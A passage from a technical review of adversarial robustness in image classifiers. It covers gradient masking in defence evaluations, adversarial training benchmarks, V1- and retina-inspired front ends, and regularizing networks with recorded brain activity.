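Zhang and colleagues caused the largest single drop in measured robustness on CIFAR-10 by replacing CrossMax with a plain average while making the perturbations, then restoring CrossMax for the test. If CrossMax had protected the network, those perturbations should have failed. Most of the apparent robustness therefore came from gradient masking, even though the perturbations often looked meaningful to people.

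The remaining 11% may partly reflect real robustness, since conventionally trained networks typically score about 0% at this limit, or it may disappear under a better attack. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images, and they could not test the larger networks behind the 72% figure because nobody had released them. Their first version contained an error that allowed perturbations up to ten times too large. Fort found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version. An attack that exceeds its size limit makes a network look weaker than it is, so testers should save the perturbed images and measure the perturbations with separate code.

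### What a convincing test includes

A credible white-box test uses the true gradient of the whole network, including any fixed front end. If a step has no useful gradient, the tester should substitute a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient. If the network behaves randomly, the tester should average the gradient over enough random draws that adding more no longer lowers the network's accuracy.

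Black-box attacks use less information about the network than white-box attacks, so if they succeed more often, something is wrong with the gradient that white-box attacks use. For example, a white-box attack left a network with thermometer encoding at 80% accuracy, but perturbations made for another network reduced it to 67%.

Accuracy should also fall to zero as the permitted perturbation grows. With no limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of a 7. Nayebi and Ganguli set no size limit in their 30-million-step attack, so its failure should have raised doubts about the attack.

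A defence can pass such checks and still be less robust than it looks. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs, including the two above, and cautioned that these might miss some cases. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied a defence that shows none of the five. It adds noise to a network's weights and learns how much to add. On 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255, the noise appeared to raise an adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise.

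Most researchers now also report accuracy under AutoAttack, which *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD with two other attacks, one of them black-box, and counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. Its settings are fixed, so researchers testing their own defence cannot accidentally choose weak ones.

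But AutoAttack does not adapt to the defence, as the CrossMax case showed. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists further examples. One network, which keeps only the most active units in each layer, scores 18.5% under AutoAttack but 7.4% under a longer attack. Testing with AutoAttack is a reasonable minimum for an ordinary network, but a network with unusual components also needs an attack designed for it.

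### Where adversarial training stands

Adversarial training has survived this scrutiny and continued to improve. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, RobustBench lists accuracies of 0% for a conventionally trained network, 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' original adversarially trained network, and 73.7% for the current best network.

ImageNet is harder, and researchers usually test it at 4/255. Reznik and colleagues confirmed the following AutoAttack results on 1,000 images:

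| Adversarially trained network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

With 1,000 images, each figure is uncertain by about three percentage points. The larger networks do much better, though their training also differed from the ResNet's. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models on RobustBench average 46.7% under AutoAttack and 73.1% on clean images. Their clean accuracy averages 8.5 points below that of conventionally trained networks with the same architecture.

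Experiments on brain-like components often use networks closer in size to the ResNet than to Swin-L, so the ResNet's 42% is the fairer comparison. A component that raised such a network's accuracy at 4/255 from 0% to 20%, under an attack designed for it, would provide real robustness, but less than half as much as adversarial training.

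## Front ends modelled on the retina and primary visual cortex

A fixed front end changes the input that the rest of the network receives, without adding attacks to the training data as adversarial training does. The best-known example is the VOneBlock, which Dapello and colleagues put in place of the first block of ordinary networks to make VOneNets. Later front ends add a model of the retina or imitate the blur of peripheral vision.

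### From pixels to simulated V1 responses

Each Gabor filter in the VOneBlock is a striped patch that fades out towards its edges:

$$g(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x' + \phi).$$

The coordinate $x'$ runs across the stripes and $y'$ along them. The spatial frequency $f$ is the number of stripe cycles per degree of visual angle, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set the size of the patch, and $\phi$ shifts the stripes sideways. The network multiplies the filter by the pixels in each part of the image and adds up the products.

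VOneNet treats a 224-pixel image as 8 degrees wide, which gives 28 pixels per degree. Its filters range from 0.5 to 5.6 cycles per degree, so their stripes repeat every 5 to 56 pixels. A pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next barely affects them. The standard VOneBlock has 512 filters, and each processes a single colour channel.

Half of the filters feed simple cells, which pass on positive responses and set negative ones to zero. The other half feed complex cells. Each complex cell combines two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. Suppose the image contains matching stripes, shifted by a phase $\varphi$. The two filters then respond with $A\cos\varphi$ and $A\sin\varphi$, and the cell adds their squares:

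$$A^2\cos^2\varphi + A^2\sin^2\varphi = A^2.$$

The sum doesn't depend on $\varphi$, so a complex cell detects stripes wherever they fall within its patch. A simple cell's response drops to zero when the stripes move by a quarter of a cycle.

The next stage adds noise. Dapello and colleagues scaled the responses to match those of monkey V1 neurons, which average 0.324 spikes per image over 25 milliseconds. The variance of the noise equals the response, so at this average the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.324} \approx 0.57$, which is larger than the signal. The rest of the network has to recover the image by pooling many unreliable units. A trained layer then compresses the 512 channels to the number that the next block expects.

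### A tie with adversarial training at very small perturbations

Dapello and colleagues compared their VOneNet version of ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, with the original ResNet50 and two other networks. One was adversarially trained at $L_\infty$ = 4/255. The other was trained on both images with adversarially chosen noise and images repainted in other styles.

| Network | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Clean images |
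|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 16.4% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| VOneResNet50 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 71.7% |
| ResNet50, adversarial training | 52.3% | 32.3% | 62.4% |
| ResNet50, noise and style training | 17.3% | 52.6% | 74.1% |

VOneResNet50 nearly matched adversarial training against white-box attacks, and did better on corrupted and clean images. It had the highest average accuracy over attacks and corruptions, 45.6% compared with 42.3% for adversarial training. The front end also made AlexNet and CORnet-S more robust to the attacks.

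But the attacks were very small. The white-box figure averages six PGD attacks, two under each of three norms. The $L_\infty$ limits were 1/1020 and 1/255, so those attacks moved no colour value by more than one of its 255 steps. The larger $L_2$ limit was 0.6, which is a root-mean-square change of 0.4 steps across the colour values. Dapello and colleagues had chosen the smaller limit under each norm to reveal differences among conventionally trained networks, and attacks at that limit hardly affected adversarially trained ones. The comparison therefore shows little of what adversarial training can do, since the adversarially trained network had been trained against changes four times as large as the largest $L_\infty$ attack.

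The tie disappears with larger perturbations. In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) trained a slightly modified VOneResNet50 and attacked it with 64 steps of PGD. Its accuracy was 62.6% at a perturbation limit of 1/1020, 30.4% at 1/255 and 1.2% at 4/255. At 4/255, the adversarially trained ResNet-101 described earlier kept 42% accuracy under AutoAttack, a harder test.

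### Why the noise matters most

Dapello and colleagues removed or altered one part of the VOneBlock at a time and retrained the network to find out which parts protect it. The table gives the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change to VOneResNet50 | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter properties sampled uniformly | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
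| No filters above 2 cycles per degree | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No filters below 2 cycles per degree | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

Without noise, white-box accuracy falls to 20.5%, only four points above the ordinary ResNet50, while accuracy on clean and corrupted images rises slightly. The noise therefore produces most of the adversarial robustness but none of the small gain on corruptions.

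However, the noise helps less without the V1 filters. When Dapello and colleagues added the same kind of noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet50, they got less than half of VOneResNet50's total improvement on attacks and corruptions.

Dapello and colleagues guarded against gradient masking by passing gradients through the whole VOneBlock to the pixels, averaging them over ten random draws at every step, and confirming that accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation limit grew. When they also switched the noise off during the attack and the test, which gives the attacker an exact gradient, more than half of the robustness gain remained. Most of the benefit at these perturbation sizes therefore comes from what the later layers learn from training on noisy responses.

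A simple classifier shows how training with noise can protect against an adversary. Suppose it decides by the sign of a weighted sum $w \cdot h$ of its inputs $h$, and that the sum is on the correct side of zero by a margin $m$. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every input adds an error with standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|$ to the sum. To be right on 98% of draws, the classifier needs a margin of about

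$$m = 2\sigma\|w\|.$$

An adversary who changes the inputs by an $L_2$ length of $\epsilon$ can shift the sum by at most $\epsilon\|w\|$, and so needs $\epsilon$ to be at least $2\sigma$ to change the answer. A classifier that has learned to withstand noise of a given size therefore also withstands every small enough deliberate change.

The faint-pixel network in the first section fits this account. It was right 98% of the time under noise with a standard deviation of 2, so the adversary needed a change of length 4 to fool it. The attack moved a hundred pixels by 0.5 each, a change of length 5, and succeeded.

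Noise protects against perturbations up to a fixed length, but the length that an $L_\infty$ limit permits grows with the number of pixels. For a standard ImageNet input, a limit of 1/255 permits a length of 1.5 and a limit of 4/255 permits 6.1. Noise can therefore protect a network at the first limit but not at the second. VOneNet adds its noise to the filters' outputs, so the length it protects against in pixel space also depends on how strongly the filters transmit a perturbation. This may be why the filters and the noise work better together than apart.

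The ablations also show that a close match to V1 is not enough to make a network robust, as Dapello and colleagues acknowledge. They had built VOneNet after finding that networks which predict V1 responses better tend to be more robust. But VOneNets with and without noise predict V1 responses about equally well, while their white-box accuracies differ by 30 points. Real neurons are noisy too, but the predictivity score does not measure noise. Noise is also not unique to biology, since engineers had already used it as a defence without reference to the brain.

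### Whether the filters need a biological mix

Sampling the filters' properties uniformly, instead of from monkey data, barely changed accuracy under white-box attack and lowered accuracy on corrupted images by about one point. Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, reached a stronger conclusion about corruptions. They trained a smaller network, ResNet18, on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes, 64 × 64 pixel images). They removed the noise stage from both front ends so that only the mix of filters differed, and trained four copies of each network.

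The uniform version's accuracy on corrupted images was 8.72% lower, in relative terms, than the biological version's. Across 15 corruptions, the reported accuracies average 22.1% for the ordinary ResNet18, 21.8% with uniform filters and 23.9% with biological ones. The biological mix thus raised accuracy by about two points over uniform filters, compared with one point in Dapello and colleagues' experiment. But in the smaller network this gain was the entire benefit of the biological front end, because uniform filters did no better than an ordinary first layer.

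Barbulescu and colleagues traced the difference to filters with very fine stripes in very small patches. These filters are rare in V1, but uniform sampling produces many of them. They respond strongly to images, and in the uniform network they had a large influence on the next layer. In the biological network, most of the influence came from somewhat coarser filters in larger patches. This explanation is plausible, but it suggests a simpler remedy than copying V1 exactly, which is to sample uniformly and leave out the very fine filters. Barbulescu and colleagues compared only the two versions, so their experiment doesn't establish that the precise biological distribution is necessary. They also tested only corruptions, and Dapello and colleagues' result gives no reason to expect a benefit against adversarial attacks.

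### Adding the retina

Before an image reaches V1, it passes through the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the middle of the brain. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, built a front end that models both. They called networks with this front end RetinaNets. Networks that also contain the VOneBlock are EVNets, short for Early Vision Networks.

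The new front end starts with light adaptation, which subtracts the local average brightness from each pixel and divides the result by that average. Doubling the light therefore doesn't change the output. For example, a pixel of 60 against an average of 50 becomes 0.2, and so does a pixel of 120 against an average of 100.

The next filter is a difference of Gaussians, a narrow Gaussian minus a wider, lower one. It responds to a small spot that is brighter than its surroundings, and hardly at all to an area of uniform brightness. Separate channels model midget cells, which carry colour and fine detail, and parasol cells, which combine the colours and cover larger areas.

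The parasol channel then applies divisive normalization, in which each unit's response is divided by the activity around it:

$$r = \frac{x}{c_{50} + \sqrt{x^2 * w}}.$$

Here $x$ is the filter's output, and the square root measures the local contrast by averaging $x^2$ over a neighbourhood with weights $w$. The constant $c_{50}$ is 0.3. When $x$ and the local contrast both increase eightfold, from 0.1 to 0.8, the response increases less than threefold, from 0.25 to 0.73. This compression should help when fog or poor light weakens an image.

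Real neurons also show push-pull inhibition: a cell that a bright spot excites is inhibited by a dark spot in the same place. A network can imitate this by subtracting the response of a filter with opposite polarity. But if the two filters are exact mirror images, the result is simply the original output:

$$\max(x,0) - \max(-x,0) = x.$$

Piper and colleagues therefore left the signed output unchanged. Push-pull can change the computation only when the opposing filters differ in more than their sign, for example in width or strength. Other researchers have built dedicated push-pull layers, but Mohammed (2025) notes that such models often lack systematic tests of adversarial robustness.

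On Tiny ImageNet, again with a ResNet18 and no noise, the two front ends together improved robustness more than either did alone, but by less than the sum of their separate gains. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, accuracy was 22.0% for the ordinary network, 24.3% with the V1 block, 24.7% with the retina block and 26.0% with both. Clean accuracy fell from 58.0% to 55.7% with both blocks. Piper and colleagues found a larger relative gain with VGG16, an older convolutional network.

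The 2025 version moved to full-size ImageNet images and ResNet50 and added noise to both the retinal and V1 stages. It also computed average brightness over the whole image and applied divisive normalization to both cell types.

| Network | Clean images | Common corruptions | PGD, 1/1020 | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 38.8% | 23.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| VOneResNet50 | 72.9% | 40.4% | 62.6% | 30.4% | 1.2% |
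| EVResNet50 | 70.4% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% | 3.0% |

The retinal stage added eight points at 1/255, but this gain again came from the noise, here added at the retinal stage. When Piper and colleagues removed the retinal noise and increased the V1 noise to keep the total variability the same, accuracy at 1/255 fell to 28.2%, below that of VOneResNet50, which has only the V1 stage.

Other removals showed that similarity to V1 and robustness do not always change together. Piper and colleagues scored each network's similarity to V1 by how closely 22 response properties, such as preferred stripe width and suppression by surrounding patterns, matched measurements from monkeys. The adversarial figures below are averages over only the six weakest attacks.

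| Network | V1 property score | Adversarial accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EVResNet50 | 0.826 | 53.8% | 41.9% |
| Without midget-type cells | 0.845 | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| Without parasol-type cells | 0.763 | 54.0% | 42.2% |
| Without divisive normalization | 0.768 | 53.5% | 41.7% |

Removing the midget-type cells made the front end more like V1 by this score but much less robust, probably because the network lost colour and fine detail. Removing either the parasol-type cells or divisive normalization made it less like V1 and barely changed its robustness. Piper and colleagues had cited earlier evidence that divisive normalization after the V1 stage improves robustness to corruptions, but in this front end it mainly improved similarity to V1. Removing the entire V1 block lowered adversarial accuracy by only two points and slightly raised corruption accuracy, to 42.7%.

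### Blur away from the point of gaze

People see sharply in less than 1% of their visual field, around the point where they are looking. Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, suggested that constantly seeing the rest of the field blurred teaches the brain to ignore fine patterns that an adversary could exploit. They tested this with R-Blur, which processes an image before it reaches the network.

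R-Blur adds Gaussian noise to the image, then makes a colour copy and a grey copy. It blurs both copies more strongly the further a pixel lies from a chosen fixation point, up to a blur width of about 11 pixels. It then mixes the copies so that colour fades towards the edges. The fixation point varies at random during training. At test time, a model of human gaze provides five fixation points for each image.

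Shah and Raj compared R-Blur with the VOneBlock and with adversarial training on ImageNet, using a widened 18-layer ResNet. They attacked the models with 25 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The $L_\infty$ perturbation limits ranged from 0.002 to 0.008, or about half a pixel level to two levels, and the $L_2$ limits went up to 2.

| Network | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Clean images |
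|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.1% | 33.6% | 70.3% |
| With VOneBlock | 11.9% | 35.8% | 68.7% |
| With R-Blur | 17.2% | 39.0% | 60.5% |
| With adversarial training | 43.5% | 34.2% | 61.3% |

R-Blur was more robust than the VOneBlock to attacks and corruptions, though it reduced clean accuracy by ten points. Neither was nearly as robust to attacks as adversarial training. These results are useful independent evidence about VOneNet because a different group trained the networks and used somewhat larger perturbations than Dapello and colleagues had. Adversarial training outperformed the VOneBlock by 32 points, compared with a gap of one point in the original comparison.

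Shah and Raj removed R-Blur's components one at a time on a ten-class dataset and found that the noise in training mattered most, followed by the varying blur. Uniform blur at nearly the maximum strength helped very little and reduced clean accuracy, so the benefit does not come simply from discarding fine detail. Using several fixation points also helped.

Shah and Raj also obtained a statistical guarantee that doesn't depend on any attack. The method, randomized smoothing, classifies 100,000 noisy copies of an image and uses the votes to calculate how large a perturbation can be without changing the majority answer. R-Blur networks trained without noise kept more than half of the guaranteed accuracy of those trained with it, so the blur provides some real robustness. A network trained only on noisy images, without R-Blur, did slightly better than R-Blur when the test noise matched the training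 noise, but R-Blur led by more than ten points on ImageNet when the test noise was doubled. These guarantees cover perturbations with an $L_2$ length of up to about 1, or 0.7 levels RMS.

### Larger images, other networks and stronger attacks

The combined retina and V1 front end raised accuracy on corrupted images by about 18% in relative terms on Tiny ImageNet, but by only 8% on full-size ImageNet. It helped with every category of corruption on Tiny ImageNet, whereas on ImageNet it reduced accuracy under weather effects such as snow and fog from 36.1% to 30.6%. The two experiments also used different networks and noise, so image size may not be the only cause of the difference in results.

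The front end adds even less to networks trained with modern methods. PRIME is a data augmentation method that trains a network on randomly transformed images. According to Piper and colleagues, it raised an ordinary ResNet50's corruption accuracy from 39.1% to 52.6%, and adding the retina and V1 stages raised this only to 53.2%. The front end still increased average accuracy under attack from 14.3% to 30.7%, so the two methods complemented each other, but almost all of the extra benefit was against small adversarial perturbations.

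The front end also improved robustness in other networks, but with a larger loss of clean accuracy. With EfficientNet-B0, a compact modern network, it raised accuracy at 1/255 from 2.0% to 31.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 68.1% to 61.4%. With CORnet-Z, a small network loosely modelled on the visual cortex, it raised accuracy at 1/255 from 0.7% to 19.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 53.2% to 44.7%. All the networks that Dapello and Piper and their colleagues combined with these front ends are convolutional, so their results are weak evidence about how a front end would affect a large vision transformer such as Swin-L, the strongest of the adversarially trained networks described earlier.

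Newer proposals have not settled these doubts. *Bioinspired CNNs for border completion in occluded images* (2026) reports that BorderNet, a small network with biologically inspired filters, recognises partly hidden digits, letters and clothes better than LeNet5, an early convolutional network, though these images are far simpler than ImageNet's. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) reports that a filter modelled on the electrical connections between neighbouring retinal cells improves adversarial robustness in several popular networks. Training does not send error signals back through the filter, but attacks on these networks still need the gradient through it.

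For the established front ends, gradient masking is a smaller concern than perturbation size. When Piper and colleagues increased the number of noise draws per attack step from 10 to 64, accuracy at 1/255 fell only marginally, though attacks designed for these networks might still lower it. At 4/255, ordinary PGD already reduces the best of them to 3%, so a stronger attack could lower accuracy little further. Averaged over all twelve of Piper and colleagues' attacks, which include larger perturbations than Dapello and colleagues used, an adversarially trained ResNet50 scored 31.3%, compared with 28.3% for EVResNet50 and 26.1% for VOneResNet50. Dapello and colleagues proposed combining a V1 front end with training-based defences. Piper and colleagues did so with PRIME, but combining one with adversarial training would test more directly whether the front end adds protection at the perturbation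 sizes where it fails alone.

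## Training networks to match recorded brain activity

Neural regularization trains an ordinary network to classify images while pulling its internal responses towards activity recorded from an animal or a person looking at pictures. A fixed front end, such as VOneNet's, contains only the properties that its designer chose to copy. With neural regularization, researchers hope the network will acquire whatever makes biological vision robust, even if nobody knows what that is. VOneNet owes most of its adversarial robustness to neuron-like noise, but most neural regularization removes the noise from the recordings before training, so any gain must come from something else.

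### From recordings to a penalty

In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) developed the method with mice. They showed the animals 5,100 grey ImageNet photographs for half a second each while recording from about 8,000 V1 neurons at once. The mice saw 100 of the photographs ten times and the rest once.

A neuron's response to one showing of a picture is unreliable, partly because the mouse moves its eyes and runs. Li, Brendel and colleagues therefore fitted a small convolutional network that predicts each neuron's response from the image, the pupil's position and size, and the running speed. Its predictions contain no random noise, and it can separate the effect of the picture from the effect of movement. They also gave each neuron $a$ a weight

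$$w_a = \frac{\sigma_a}{\eta_a},$$

where $\sigma_a$ measures how much its average response varies between images and $\eta_a$ how much its response varies between showings of the same image. A second factor reduced the weight of neurons that the model predicted badly.

The next step compares images in pairs. Let $r_i$ be the list of weighted, predicted responses to image $i$, and $\bar r$ the average list over all images. The similarity of two images is

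$$S_{ij} = \frac{(r_i - \bar r)\cdot(r_j - \bar r)}{\|r_i - \bar r\|\,\|r_j - \bar r\|}.$$

The similarity between two images is 1 if they evoke the same pattern of activity, 0 if the patterns are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. For the repeated photographs, similarities from the predictive model had a correlation of 0.73 with similarities averaged over all the repeats, compared with 0.39 for similarities from single showings.

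The classifier's own similarities, $S^{\text{CNN}}$, come from the same formula applied to its units. Nobody knows in advance which layer should correspond to V1, so the network computes similarities at five layers and learns how much weight to give each. Nearly all the weight usually ends up on one early layer. The combined loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \left(z_{ij}^{\text{CNN}} - z_{ij}^{\text{neural}}\right)^2,$$

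where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual classification loss, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and each $z$ is the arctanh of the corresponding similarity $S$. The function arctanh stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so small differences between very similar images count for more.

Take three images and just two neurons, whose responses, after subtracting the average, are (3, 4) to image A, (4, 3) to B and (4, −3) to C. Each list has length 5, so the similarity of A and B is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. The same calculation gives 0 for A and C and 0.28 for B and C. Suppose the classifier's similarities are different:

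| Pair | Neurons | Classifier | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.96 | 0.50 | 1.95 |
| A and C | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B and C | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

About 95% of the penalty comes from the pair A and B, because the mouse's responses to these two pictures are nearly the same and the classifier's are not. Training therefore mainly makes the classifier's responses to A and B more similar.

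This loss includes no perturbed images, so a network could match every similarity among 5,000 clean photographs and still change its response sharply when one of them is altered slightly. Neural regularization improves robustness only if the features that reproduce the clean similarities also happen to be stable under small changes to the image.

### Results with mouse data

Li, Brendel and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on grayscale CIFAR-10 images with this penalty, then tested it on images with added Gaussian noise. At the highest noise level, it classified about 50% of the images correctly, compared with about 20% for a network trained without the penalty. The penalty slightly lowered accuracy on clean images.

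For the adversarial tests, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer on each of 1,000 images, using PGD for the $L_\infty$ norm and an attack that follows the network's decision boundary for $L_2$. They compared the mouse target with two controls. The first shuffled the mouse similarities, so the network might be trained to treat A and C in the example above as nearly identical. The second used similarities from VGG19, an ordinary image classifier. The table gives the median smallest perturbation, with the $L_\infty$ sizes converted to levels out of 255.

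| Similarity target | $L_\infty$, levels | $L_2$ length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| VGG19 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Mouse V1, shuffled | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Mouse V1 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The mouse target did best under both norms, but the shuffled target achieved about half the gain. Some of the benefit therefore comes from adding this kind of penalty, regardless of the recorded activity. The gains are also small. Li, Brendel and colleagues quote a median of 0.029, or 7.4 levels, for adversarial training, more than eight times the figure for the mouse target. They suggest combining the two methods.

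Gradient masking is less of a worry here than with the defences described earlier, because the penalty applies only during training and the result is an ordinary network. Li, Brendel and colleagues also argue that masking is unlikely because attacks that change as few pixels as possible worked equally well on all their networks. The caption of the figure with these results weakens this argument, because it lists such attacks among those that the regularized network resisted better.

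### Predicting the responses of monkey V1

A network can also learn to predict the recorded responses directly, instead of matching similarities. In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) recorded 458 V1 neurons in two awake monkeys that viewed about 24,000 photographs. They trained a VGG19 network to classify greyscale Tiny ImageNet images and to predict the neurons' responses from one of its early layers.

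Li, Brendel and colleagues argued that prediction constrains a network less than similarity does. The prediction stage can compensate for many changes in the layer beneath it, or use only a few of that layer's units. The layer can therefore predict neural activity well even if its overall organisation differs from the brain's.

Safarani and colleagues let training set the balance between the two tasks:

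$$L = \frac{1}{\sigma_c^2}L_{\text{class}} + \frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2}L_{\text{neural}} + \log\sigma_c + \log\sigma_n.$$

The network learns $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_n$ along with its other weights. A larger $\sigma_n$ reduces the weight on the neural loss but increases the $\log\sigma_n$ term. For a given neural loss, the best choice is $\sigma_n^2 = L_{\text{neural}}$, which turns the neural terms into $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\log L_{\text{neural}}$. The classification terms take the same form apart from a constant. Cutting either loss by a tenth therefore lowers the total loss by the same amount, whatever units the two losses are in.

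Most of the networks learned from predicted neural responses to all 100,000 training images. A separate model, fitted to the monkeys' recorded brain activity, made these predictions. Safarani and colleagues then tested the networks on images with 14 common types of corruption. For each type, they divided the network's accuracy by that of an ordinary VGG19, and they averaged the ratios to get a score.

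| Neural target | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Predicted responses, shuffled | 98% |
| Recorded responses | 109% |
| Predicted responses | 118% |

Training on responses shuffled across images gave no benefit, so the gain depended on which image evoked which response. Robustness improved for 9 of the 14 corruptions, mainly noise, blur and digital distortions, but not for weather. Clean accuracy fell from 49.3% to 46.3%.

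Another of their experiments suggests that the monkey data are less essential than they first appear. They trained the early layers of a network on corrupted images, fitted a stage to predict V1 responses from those layers, and used its output on clean images as the target for a new network. The new network became nearly as robust as its teacher in most cases, and more robust than the one that learned from the monkey model, though its training included no corrupted images. Robustness can therefore transfer between systems through responses to clean images alone, and an artificial teacher can supply much of it.

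### Other recordings and other ways to match them

Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, wanted a penalty that could ignore unreliable neurons and capture complicated relationships. They used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for a weighted sum of the network's units and a weighted sum of the neurons that rise and fall together as the image changes. If $x$ and $y$ are the two sets of responses, it chooses weights $a$ and $b$ to maximize

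$$\rho = \frac{a^{T}\Sigma_{xy}\,b}{\sqrt{a^{T}\Sigma_{xx}\,a}\,\sqrt{b^{T}\Sigma_{yy}\,b}},$$

where $\Sigma_{xy}$ holds the covariances between units and neurons, and $\Sigma_{xx}$ and $\Sigma_{yy}$ those within each set. It then finds further pairs of sums in the same way. The deep version first passes each set through a small network of its own. This makes the match more flexible, but it also means that the small networks can do some of the matching that the classifier was supposed to learn.

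Pirlot and colleagues applied the penalty to CORnet-Z, using V1 recordings from three anaesthetized monkeys that were shown 956 natural images and gratings. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 47.4% to 52.3%. Using shuffled recordings instead gave an accuracy within 0.4 points of that, and random numbers did almost as well. With a ResNet50, the best accuracy was only half a point above the 68.1% achieved without regularization.

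The networks trained on real and shuffled data differed more under attack. Real recordings protected the network better than shuffled ones against weak and moderate attacks, but random numbers protected it better than real recordings against strong ones. Pirlot and colleagues used only the one-step FGSM attack, which had also made saturated networks look almost invulnerable, so even the ranking at moderate strength is uncertain.

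Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024) used human EEG recordings in *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*. EEG measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp and is far cheaper than recording inside an animal's brain. Ten people had viewed 16,540 photographs of objects four times each. The researchers trained networks with a ResNet50 backbone to name the object and predict the signal at 17 electrodes over the back of the head. They trained a network for each combination of 24 ways of attaching the prediction stage, ten people's data and three random starting points, for a total of 720 networks.

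Against attacks stronger than FGSM, the best design raised accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points for PGD under $L_2$, 4.4 for PGD under $L_\infty$ and 7.6 for another optimization-based attack. A simpler design gained only one to two points. Shuffled and random signals also made the best design more robust, though real EEG helped most.

Designs that predicted the EEG better also tended to gain more robustness, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61. The correlation was strongest for the EEG signal about a tenth of a second after the picture appeared. This doesn't establish that the EEG caused the gain, because the designs differ in which layers feed the prediction stage, and that choice could affect prediction and robustness separately.

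Late visual areas are a natural target because they represent objects more directly than V1 does. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) trained networks to match recordings from monkey IT. They measured the match with centred kernel alignment, which, like the mouse penalty, compares the similarities between images in one system with those in the other. According to Guo, Choksi and colleagues, this training improved robustness to white-box attacks and brought the networks' errors closer to people's. The sensitivity of single IT sites, described earlier, may limit such gains, because a network that copied IT site by site would inherit that sensitivity.

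### Replacing the mouse with pixels

Shuffling keeps the similarity values but assigns them to the wrong images, so a shuffled control tests whether any penalty of the same form would work. It can't test whether the useful part of the real target is information much simpler than brain activity, such as whether two photographs are bright in the same places.

Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, ran that test on the mouse regularizer. They treated each photograph as a list of pixel values and computed the similarities between photographs with the formula used for the neurons. These similarities had a correlation of 0.83 with those from the mouse model.

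Using pixel similarities as the target helped somewhat against Gaussian noise and a black-box boundary attack, but not against perturbations made for another network. Attias and colleagues then exaggerated the similarities:

$$S_{ij}^{\text{Th}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_{ij}^{\text{pixel}} > 0.8\\ -1 & \text{if } S_{ij}^{\text{pixel}} < -0.8\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In practice they used values just short of 1 and −1, because arctanh is infinite at exactly 1 and −1. If the three images in the earlier example had pairwise pixel similarities of 0.96, 0 and 0.28, the targets would be 1, 0 and 0. The network would learn to treat A and B as the same picture and C as unrelated to either.

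With this target, the network performed about as well as one regularized with the mouse data on all three tests. Even 100 photographs gave a useful gain. The one obvious difference between the two sets of similarities is that the mouse model's values spread over a wider range than the pixels'. Thresholding may work because it reproduces this difference. If so, the mouse data contributed little beyond the wider range.

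Attias and colleagues compared the two regularizers using only black-box attacks and common corruptions, so the two might perform differently under PGD. Neither protected the network against SimBA, a black-box attack that makes one small change at a time and keeps those that lower the network's confidence in the right answer.

### Coarse detail and fine detail

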